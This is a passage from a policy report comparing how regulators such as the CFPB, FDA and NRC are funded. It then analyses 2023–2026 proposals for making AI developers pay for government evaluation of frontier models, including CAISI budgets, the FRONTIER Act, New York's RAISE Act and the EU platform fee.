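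Three federal trial judges have rejected that reading, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. The first ruled in Washington on 30 December 2025 in a case brought by the employees' union, and the second in California in March 2026 in a case brought by community groups. In the third case, brought by 22 states and the District of Columbia, Judge Ann Aiken of Oregon ruled on 25 September that earnings ordinarily means revenue. She pointed out that the Justice Department had subtracted interest but no other expenses, which makes its version an odd definition of profit and would make the bureau's income depend on interest rates. She held that the director has a duty to request what the bureau needs, and hers was the first of the three rulings to also find a constitutional violation, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates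 CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

In *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong*, the lawyer Kaplinsky (2026) makes a serious case for the other side. He reads "earnings" as profits and thinks that reading the word as revenue raises its own constitutional problem. If the bureau needs more money, he says, it should ask Congress for an appropriation. He also notes that the consumer finance industry supports, at least in part, many of the rules the bureau now plans to write. The industry may therefore want the bureau to last long enough to revise the rules.

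The bureau has appealed the California ruling, which ordered it to keep requesting funds and set no time limit, according to Ballard Spahr's *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila's Funding Decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026). A reversal could reopen the question. Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* describes the cutoff as a "now-suspended policy". In June 2026 a federal appeals court also blocked an attempt to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the bureau's staff, according to *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026).

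### Approval and supervision compared

| Regulator | Who pays | Who controls the amount | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | Drug companies, with some tax money | Congress, yearly and at each renewal | Fees continued, support staff lost |
| NRC | Plants and applicants | Congress, yearly | Budget up 3%, direct staff down 7% |
| PCAOB | Listed companies and brokers | SEC, yearly | Closure failed, budget down 9% |
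| CFPB | Federal Reserve | Director, under a cap set by Congress | Cap down 46%, cutoff blocked in court |

Income from outside ordinary taxes is not enough to keep an agency at full strength. In every case, someone in government could restrict the money, or cut the staff without touching the money. The CFPB, on paper the most insulated of the four, came closest to running out of money. Its union, community groups and state governments kept it funded by going to court, relying on a statute under which the Federal Reserve "shall transfer" the money. Their case would have been weaker if the law had merely allowed the transfer.

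The cases also give some support to the idea that companies defend a regulator more readily when they pay it for approvals than when they pay it for supervision. Drug companies fought for the FDA's reviewers in 2013 and 2017. The plant owners who pay most of the NRC's assessments have pressed for lower bills, and it is hard to find listed companies campaigning for the audit board's budget. The NRC is the most useful comparison because both kinds of payer deal with the same agency, and there the applicants' advocates worried that it would have too few staff.

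But needing a licence did not lead every applicant to support the regulator, as the start-ups' lawsuit shows. A firm that sees little value in approval, or thinks it can get around the regulator, may prefer to spend its money trying to escape oversight.

Four agencies are too few to show that the power to approve products explains how regulators fared. The FDA also has the support of patients and a fee law that Congress must renew every five years. Many Republicans have opposed the CFPB since its creation, and it might have been just as vulnerable if it had licensed loans before lenders could sell them. The NRC's budget grew while the White House and both parties in Congress wanted more reactors, so lobbying by its applicants may have contributed little to the increase. Supervisory regulators with the same kind of funding have also fared differently. Banks' assessments still fund the OCC,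 while Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision after its largest payer failed.

Standards can change even when a regulator's budget is steady. The NRC has more money than in 2025 and is rewriting most of its reactor rules under a presidential order, and the audit board is relaxing standards it adopted two years ago. The companies that pay may welcome both changes, but the immediate push for each came from officials chosen by the president, and a tax-funded agency would have been open to the same pressure.

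## 2023–2026: proposals and laws that make AI developers pay for oversight

Taxpayers fund the two main government offices that test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and neither office charges developers for its tests. The American office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department that the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed several ways to make developers pay for oversight, and New York has enacted one.

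### Testing on tax money

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That would cover the FDA's fees on about two new drug applications. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office to a bill she co-wrote, puts CAISI's funding at $15 million. UK AISI has about £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. That funding ratio is consistent with the $15 million figure, but if CAISI receives $10 million, UK AISI's budget is nearly nine times as large.

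CAISI has problems besides funding. No developer or federal official has to act on its findings, and its tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026, according to Transformer. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it appears to have more influence. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

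CAISI currently makes no decision that a developer needs, so it has nothing to charge a user fee for. Congress could give it a power that developers cannot avoid, such as licensing, and charge them for its use. Otherwise, any money from developers would have to come through an assessment.

So far Congress has mostly discussed paying for oversight with tax money. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced H.R. 9363, a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum, then withdrew it because he could not yet know what the office would require. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the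 amendment.

The following month Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. He said the people who can test these models would easily earn more at a private company.

An authorisation only permits spending, and the appropriations committees decide separately how much money an office gets. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in June that he was seeking more money for CAISI in the fiscal 2027 budget, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Six weeks after that fiscal year began on 1 October, the Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) spending bill for the Commerce Department was still a draft.

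### Borrowing from the FDA

The idea of charging developers came partly from people who wanted an FDA for AI. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, looked to the FDA's oversight of medicines and devices for lessons on foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. A policy brief by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, cites the FDA's fees as an example to follow.

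Daniel Carpenter, whose studies linked FDA deadlines to later safety problems, was more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell gave several reasons why simply copying the FDA's approval system would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of the possible harms, the risks may spread from one system or user to others, and many actors are involved between training a model and using it. They thought regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests.

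AI developers keep changing models after release, which makes it harder to decide when to charge them a fee. The FDA doesn't have this difficulty because a drug application covers one medicine and its stated uses. If each new AI model carried a fee, a developer could save money by calling it an update. An annual charge on the company avoids this, but it brings in no extra money when a developer releases five models in a year instead of one. The American bills of 2026 include no per-model fee like the FDA's application fee.

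### The draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. CAISI could also collect fees from large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue, and from independent verification organizations, private bodies that CAISI would license to audit those developers. CAISI could also pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows, which would help with the hiring problem Kratsios described.

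A charge for a verifier's licence would be a user fee, since the verifier could not do the work without the licence. A charge on developers would probably be closer to an assessment. The summary gives no rates and no rule for dividing the cost between fees and taxes. It describes the fee authority as "additional", which suggests the fees would add to the appropriation, as drug companies insisted theirs should in 1992. But it mentions no trigger. If CAISI collected $30 million in fees, nothing in the summary would stop Congress from cutting a $100 million appropriation to $70 million, leaving the total unchanged.

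*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the draft ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters therefore split it into smaller bills. The bills assigned to the Science Committee cleared it that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The split also separated CAISI's funding from the safety rules for developers. H.R. 9363 would give CAISI $20 million a year, a fifth of the draft's figure, while a separate bill contains the safety rules and a much narrower fee.

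### What the FRONTIER Act would charge for

That separate bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would give the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary.

The bill's duties depend on a developer's size. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A company with $3 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending would be large but not very large, because its revenue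 is below the $5 billion threshold.

Starting a year after the bill became law, every large developer would have to register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. It would file a statement of its owners, offices and contacts, renew it every year, and pay a fee. The Under Secretary would have to set the fees at a level "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection", which covers only the register.

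The fee would therefore pay only for keeping a list of companies, not for testing models, reading incident reports or licensing verifiers. The bill has no formula for dividing the cost, but if the register cost $1 million a year, an equal split among ten companies would be $100,000 each. Because every large developer owes the charge each year, it is an assessment, even though the bill calls it a fee.

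Ability to pay does not explain why the fee is so narrow. A company that only just qualifies as very large spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, and the entire $100 million a year in the June draft would be about 3 per cent of that.

A developer that failed to pay would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year. Other breaches of the reporting rules carry up to $1 million a day. The higher penalty might also apply to registration, which is in the same section of the bill, but the $10,000 penalty is specific to registration.

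It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could spend the fees, which would normally go to the Treasury. Congress can make exceptions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, for example, would let another part of the Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration, keep and use $12 million in fees "notwithstanding section 3302 of title 31", the statute that sends such money to the Treasury. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause and authorises no appropriation, so the register's fees could go unspent, as the EPA's engine fees did.

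The office would also need experts well before any fees arrived, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance said of reviewers at the nuclear regulator. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on developers' safety plans, on licensing and overseeing verifiers, and on which changes to a model count as substantial, but the registration requirement would start only after a year.

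No fee would cover the largest oversight tasks, so taxpayers would have to pay for them. Large developers would send the Under Secretary summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers would report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and the Under Secretary would have to review each report. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the government would have to produce adequate evidence for the suspension, which would take staff who understand the models at least as well as CAISI's testers do.

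### Paying auditors and verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would probably spend far more on private firms than on the registration fee. Each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was following its own published safety plan. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size could depend on the audit's results.

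That clause would allow a flat fee of $2 million but not an additional $500,000 for a clean report. The developer still chooses the auditor and negotiates the price, and the clause does not prevent it from replacing the auditor the year after a critical report.

Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organization. The verifier would judge whether a developer's plan is good enough, whereas an auditor checks whether the developer has followed it. A plan is good enough if the developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not see the final version first and ask for changes.

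The bill sets no terms for paying the verifier. It requires a very large developer to "retain" one, but the ban on payment by results appears only in the section on auditors. The Under Secretary could add a similar ban for verifiers through the conflict-of-interest rules that the bill requires. Verifiers would also have to disclose their sources of funding and revenue.

An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose the licence if a material change compromises that independence. The bill does not define independence. If income from developers counted against a verifier, it could be disqualified by taking its first client, because the companies that must hire verifiers are very large developers. Otherwise, the requirement would cover little more than ownership, staff and other funding. The Under Secretary's rules would have to decide whether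 developer income counts, so they matter as much to how verifiers are funded as anything in the bill.

After a serious incident, for example, the Under Secretary could also require a developer to obtain a further assessment, or require the verifier to submit a report. The developer would presumably pay for the assessment, but the bill leaves open who would pay for the report. The June draft would have let CAISI charge verifiers fees. The FRONTIER Act has no licence fee, so taxpayers would pay for licensing and supervising verifiers.

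The bill's sponsors seem to expect problems with the verifiers' independence. GAO would report to Congress every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity, and any threats to their independence from the industry, and would recommend changes in the law. Developers' payments would not necessarily bias the verifiers, but the bill leaves both the choice of verifier and the price to the developer.

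### New York's assessment

New York has already enacted a broader charge. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts oversight of the largest developers in an office at the state's Department of Financial Services. According to published accounts, the developers will cover the office's costs through pro rata assessments. The department already charges banks and insurers this way.

A pro rata assessment divides the office's costs among several firms, and each firm's share depends on the measure used to divide them. If the office cost $6 million a year and covered three developers, equal shares would be $2 million each. If the firms had 80, 15 and 5 per cent of their combined revenue, revenue-based shares would be $4.8 million, $900,000 and $300,000. Under either method, developers pay for all of the office's work, while the federal registration fee would pay only for a register.

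The FRONTIER Act could undo much of this. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas of catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reports. The second area includes rules that require developers to register before they can release a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists New York's law, California's SB 53, and Illinois's SB 315 among the bill's targets. A court might decide that charging developers for a state office's running costs is not a substantive obligation. But an office that could no longer enforce most of its rules would have few costs to recover. In that case, a federal law that charges developers very little would have displaced a state law that charges them more.

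The June draft would have blocked state rules on how companies develop AI models for three years after it became law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft appeared soon after Illinois legislators passed a bill on frontier models. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into a national standard. That description did not mention New York's funding method.

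### Europe's fee on large platforms

The European Union has the closest working example of a levy on large technology companies. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on illegal content and other risks online, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 2023 it has charged them an annual fee to recover the cost of supervision. It planned to collect about €45 million for 2024.

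In simplified form, each service's fee is the smaller of two amounts:

C × u / U and 0.0005 × N

where C is the Commission's estimated cost, u is the service's monthly users in the EU, U is the total for all the services it supervises, and N is the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year. The second amount is a cap of 0.05 per cent of net income, which applies to everything a provider owes for all its services. Take a provider with one service, a tenth of all the users, and €5 billion in net income. Its share of a €45 million bill would be €4.5 million, but the cap would reduce it to €2.5 million. If it made a loss, it would pay nothing.

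Meta objected that loss-making companies with many users paid nothing and left others to cover the difference. The same cap would matter even more for AI, because a frontier developer that spent more than it earned would owe nothing, however many people used its models and however much work it made for the regulator. A cap based on revenue or AI spending would avoid this, although companies that had yet to make a profit would then have to pay.

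Meta and TikTok challenged their fees at the EU's General Court, which ruled for them in September 2025. The court found that the method of counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set the method in a delegated act, which the European Parliament and member governments can block, rather than in its decisions on each company. The court annulled those decisions but kept their effects in place temporarily so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

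The ruling concerned procedure and did not question the EU's power to charge such a fee. It does show that disputes are likely over how users are counted, because the number of users determines each company's share. A levy on AI developers would also need a measure for dividing the fee, and computing power, revenue, users and AI spending would each favour different companies. The FRONTIER Act uses revenue and spending to decide who must register, but has no measure for how much each company pays.

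The EU's AI Act of 2024 created no comparable annual levy on the developers of general-purpose models, although the Commission supervises them too. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but fines depend on breaches and so cannot provide steady income.

### The terms side by side

| Measure | Who pays | Basis | Amount | Who receives it | Status |
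|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI budget | US taxpayers | Yearly appropriation | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | CAISI | In force |
| UK AISI budget | UK taxpayers | Government budget | About £66 million a year | UK AISI | In force |
| H.R. 9363 | US taxpayers | Authorisation | $20 million a year | CAISI | Cleared committee, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | US taxpayers, large developers, verifiers | Authorisation plus fees | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, with fee rates unstated | CAISI | Split into separate bills |
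| FRONTIER Act, registration | Large developers | Cost of the register | No fixed sum | Under Secretary collects | Introduced July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Large developers | Contract, with no payment by results | Negotiated | Private auditor | Introduced July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Very large developers | Contract, with no payment terms in the bill | Negotiated | Licensed verifier | Introduced July 2026 |
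| New York's RAISE Act | Largest developers | Pro rata share of the office's costs | Depends on costs | State oversight office | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU platform fee | Largest platforms and search engines | Share of users | Up to 0.05% of worldwide net income | European Commission | Charged since 2023, with the Meta and TikTok decisions annulled in 2025 |

Only the New York and EU charges are designed to fund a public supervisor's work as a whole. The FRONTIER Act would direct most of developers' spending to firms they hire.

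Developers have supported government testing without offering to fund it through a levy. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than sixty companies, non-profits and universities in asking Congress to give CAISI's predecessor a permanent basis in law. According to Saxena, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. Agreeing to pay an auditor is a smaller concession than agreeing to a levy, because the company keeps control of the auditor's contract, while levy money would go to an office it does not control.

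At that time Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. In the November elections Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which would give New York's office and its assessments a better chance of surviving. It would also require more incident reports, along with disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new ones. None of the reported changes concerns the registration fee or the payment of verifiers. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have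 to reintroduce it.

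## Would fees give frontier model evaluation lasting support?

Drug companies helped protect the FDA's review budget in 2013 and 2017, and four features of the drug fee programme gave them reason to. A company could not sell a drug until the FDA approved it. Waiting cost the company more than the fee. The triggers would shut off the fees if tax funding fell below a floor, so companies also had a stake in the tax money. And the fees had to be renewed every five years, in a bill that patient groups and legislators supported because it included changes they wanted.

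One agency's experience cannot establish a general rule, but other cases fit the same pattern. Generic drug makers needed FDA approval in 1992 but refused to pay fees because their waits were getting shorter. Nuclear plant owners, who already have their licences, have mostly asked the NRC for lower fees.

### Tests that no release has to wait for

By May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers can release a model without waiting for the results. President Trump's June 2026 executive order kept testing voluntary. It told agencies to design a framework in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other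 trusted partners, and it ruled out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Developers have reasons to take part anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), a think-tank commentary, argued that voluntary testing would help them avoid a public backlash and perhaps "more onerous, formal requirements". A developer with that motive will support CAISI while stricter rules look likely, but it does not need CAISI to be quick or well staffed. A fee would probably weaken the arrangement, since a developer could avoid paying by declining the test.

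Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier could stop a release only indirectly, by referring an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The verifier would have to make the referral within 72 hours of finding the risk. Releases would not have to wait for its regular reports. Developers would pay the verifier directly, so the fees would not fund a public evaluator.

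The bill also gives the largest developers a reason to want a weak licensing office. In the text before the U.S. House, their duty to hire a verifier begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to do the work. If the office had too few staff to license anyone, the duty would not begin.

New York's office will supervise developers without approving their models. Its assessments should give it steady income, because developers cover whatever the office costs. This could insulate its budget well, but it gives developers no reason to want a bigger office. They are more likely to press for lower bills, as the nuclear plant owners did.

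### How Washington held back models in 2026

Although no law required approval, the federal government held back models in 2026. Transformer reports that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, formally made the decision on the Anthropic models. In Transformer's account, the outcome came from a contest among people close to the president, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser; Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have had less influence. Officials reportedly briefed Chris Fall, CAISI's head, on what the model could do, and his office appears to have tested it days before it went offline, but the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. Fall later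 held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further and says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants formal rules to replace such holds, so it has a reason to stress them. Transformer describes only two episodes.

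A developer whose model is offline wants it back quickly, but it would pay for more CAISI testers only if their results could end the hold. In 2026, a company had more to gain by persuading the Treasury Secretary. The holds gave the government power over developers' revenue without giving CAISI any of it. They may have made developers want clearer rules, but not necessarily a larger evaluator.

The office has since moved closer to the people who decide. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although most proposals still call it CAISI. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News. It had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).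 Its tests might now count for more in the next hold, but no rule requires that. A company asked to fund them could not know whether faster testing would get its model back sooner.

The FRONTIER Act would strengthen that link. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them, so a developer that had fixed the problem would want competent testers to confirm the fix at once. But the orders would lapse unless the Secretary made a new finding, so the developer would also benefit if the office lacked the staff to make one.

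### What a day of delay is worth

If Congress charged the five companies with testing agreements equal shares of the full $100 million a year that the June 2026 draft would have authorised for CAISI, each would owe $20 million a year. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. At that rate, its share would equal less than four hours of revenue, and the entire $100 million would equal about 19 hours.

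A day's delay does not cost a full day's revenue, because customers keep paying for older models while they wait. The company loses the extra money that the new model would have brought in. The delay that costs as much as the fee, in days, is

d = F / (g × R)

where F is the company's yearly fee, R is its daily revenue and g is the proportion by which the new model would raise revenue. With F at $20 million and R at $129 million:

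| Revenue the new model adds | Cost of one day's delay | Delay that costs as much as the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $25.8 million | 0.8 days |
| 10% | $12.9 million | 1.6 days |
| 5% | $6.4 million | 3.1 days |
| 1% | $1.3 million | 15.5 days |

These figures count revenue without subtracting the cost of running the models. If half of the extra revenue went on computing, the delays in the last column would double. But the fee covers a whole year, so a developer with three releases could recover it from a third of the delay on each. Delay also costs more if customers who switch to a rival during the wait don't come back.

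A drug that sells $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so the current application fee of $4.6 million equals a little over three days of sales. A company of Anthropic's size could justify a $20 million fee just as easily, provided the money shortened a wait.

A $20 million charge would be a heavier burden for smaller developers. A company that barely counts as very large under the FRONTIER Act has revenue of $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so the charge would take more than four days' revenue. A company just above the lower threshold, with $50 million over three years, would owe more than a year's revenue. An equal split would therefore be unworkable if the charge applied to every large developer.

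Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. The FRONTIER Act would charge $10,000 for a day without registration, an amount Anthropic earned about every seven seconds at its May revenue rate.

### A deadline that lets the model ship

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. Khan (2026) reviewed it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for finishing an evaluation, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could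 release the model without penalty.

That last rule removes most of the developer's reason to pay for a better-staffed evaluator. Let T be the number of days CAISI needs and D the legal limit in days. The developer would wait T days without the rule, but only the shorter of T and D with it. OpenAI's blueprint sets no limit, so the table uses 60 days.

| Extra staff cut the evaluation | Days saved if release must wait | Days saved with a 60-day limit |
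|---|---|---|
| From 120 days to 90 | 30 | 0 |
| From 90 days to 45 | 45 | 15 |
| From 50 days to 30 | 20 | 20 |

If a new model adds 10 per cent to revenue of $129 million a day, the 30 days saved in the first row are worth about $386 million. With the deadline, they are worth nothing, because the company could have released on day 60 anyway. Extra staff help the developer only if CAISI could finish before the deadline. Companies therefore have the least reason to pay an evaluator that is far behind, even though it needs the money most.

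When the FDA misses its goal date for reviewing a drug, the company still cannot sell it. Short staffing at the agency can therefore delay sales, so the company has a reason to pay for more reviewers.

A developer may even be worse off if the evaluation is finished. Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan, a developer that disagreed with CAISI could still release its model but would have to publish CAISI's findings. If the evaluation missed its deadline, the developer would have no unwelcome findings to publish.

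The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, has a similar rule with higher stakes. It would have the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, review covered models for 30 days, extendable by another 30. Developers could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but they could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, MeriTalk reports.

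Suppose the NSA has too few staff to finish evaluating a model within 60 days, and the developer waits the full 60. With more staff it would finish on day 45, but it might then require changes that take 40 days. If the chance of that is 25 per cent, the expected wait with more staff is 45 + 0.25 × 40, or 55 days. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected wait is 65 days, and the developer is better off with the smaller staff. On these figures, developers would support a larger staff only if they thought the chance of required changes was below 37.5 per cent.

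There are good reasons to let the model ship. Without a deadline, the government could block a release simply by neglecting to review it, and a developer should not suffer because Congress gave the evaluator too little money. Khan accepts that OpenAI's design avoids setting up a single government censor. Her alternatives are to match funding to the number of evaluations, or to give a late evaluator a limited extension instead of allowing automatic release. An extension would make extra staff more valuable to developers, who would face a longer wait that those staff could shorten. But if release were still automatic when the extension ended, an evaluator too slow to meet the longer deadline would remain worthless to them.

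### Taxpayer floors and renewals

The arrangements also lack the legal terms that tied drug companies to the FDA's budget.

| Arrangement | Can it stop a release? | Does slow work cost the payer? | Floor for tax funding | Regular renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every five years |
| Voluntary CAISI testing | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Only through an emergency order | No | No | No |
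| New York's assessments | No | No | No, developers cover the costs | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | It can delay one but not block it | Only up to the deadline | No | No |

Congress could easily copy a trigger from the drug law that stops fees if the appropriation falls below a set amount. But the trigger would not protect the appropriation if developers could release their models after a deadline like OpenAI's. Suppose taxpayers gave CAISI $10 million and five developers paid $18 million each, with the trigger set at $10 million. If Congress cut the appropriation by one dollar, CAISI would lose $90 million in fees. Drug companies would fight such a cut because they would be left waiting for approval. AI developers would each save $18 million and could still release their models after the deadline, so some might welcome the cut.

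Preemption is the provision most likely to make many parties want an AI law renewed. Developers want one national standard instead of differing state laws, and OpenAI asks for one in its blueprint. According to Saxena, the June 2026 draft would have blocked some state laws for three years and let Congress renew the block. If CAISI's fees expired on the same day as the block, developers would need a new law to keep those state laws blocked, and supporters of testing would need it to keep CAISI funded.

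That would be a strong incentive, but Congress might separate the two at renewal, as it separated the drug fees from disputed additions in 2022. Many Democrats objected to the draft's preemption, and they will control both chambers from January 2027. ARI instead proposes that its whole regime end after nine years unless Congress renews it. The evaluator would be secure for longer than under the drug law's five-year term, but developers would have fewer occasions to bargain on its behalf.

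### Developers who ask for testing

Some developers want government testing even though nothing compels them to seek it. OpenAI's blueprint asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, give it enough money and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Eight days later, Anthropic published a plan modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under it, the government could block a model that failed its tests or reverse its release. Of the proposals here, Anthropic's would put developers in the position closest to a drug company's, and they would be most likely to support fees under it.

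The government also has classified intelligence and specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which developers cannot easily buy. OpenAI's blueprint cites these resources as a reason to rely on the government. A company might pay for a test that used them even if it could release its model without one. It might also want a respected evaluator's report to show customers, or to avoid another sudden hold.

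These are reasons to use CAISI, and perhaps to speak up for it, but they don't show that developers would pay for it. OpenAI asks Congress to appropriate the money. Large developers can say they support testing without paying for it, so a levy would better show how much they want it.

Other firms may prefer a weak office. The reactor start-ups that sued to escape NRC licensing thought they would do better without it, and Countrywide may have moved to the thrift supervisor partly because it expected weaker oversight. An AI developer that expects bad findings, or whose customers mostly do not care about them, would have similar motives. Khan also notes that a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot observe what people later do with the model. Such a developer may expect more trouble from evaluators than a company that keeps control of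 its model would.

Rivals would also object to how the bill was split. If the five companies paid in proportion to revenue and one earned half of the total, it would owe $50 million and help pay for quicker reviews of its competitors' models. If they paid equally, the smallest would complain, as Meta did when loss-making platforms did not have to pay the European fee. A newcomer would pay the levy on top of the cost of complying with the rules. Khan compares the audit and evaluation requirements to a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier tier. Charging each company by the hour for its own evaluations, as the NRC does for licensing, would reduce these complaints but leave CAISI short of money in a year with few evaluations.

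Competition also affects how much a faster evaluation is worth. If every developer waits 60 days, none loses customers to another because of the wait, so shortening the queue for all of them is worth less to each than the earlier arithmetic suggests. The market leader may even prefer a slow evaluator, because it would delay rivals' new models.

### A statute or a larger appropriation

Congress could instead make CAISI permanent by law. In January 2026 Representative Obernolte said it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported writing CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on standards, so supporters of a permanent office may still disagree about whether it should test models.

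A statute would help if it imposed duties that courts could enforce, as they have enforced the consumer bureau's funding law, but it would not protect the staff by itself, as the FDA's 2025 layoffs showed. A law requiring CAISI to test certain models and publish the results would provide grounds to sue if CAISI stopped, although Congress would have to specify who could sue.

A larger appropriation would be the simplest way to pay for more testing. Using mid-2025 figures, the Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimated that an expanded CAISI would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. If five developers split the running costs equally, each would pay $13 million to $31 million a year. The set-up money would be needed first, because highly secure computing takes a long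 time to build, and taxpayers are better placed to provide it regardless of who pays the running costs.

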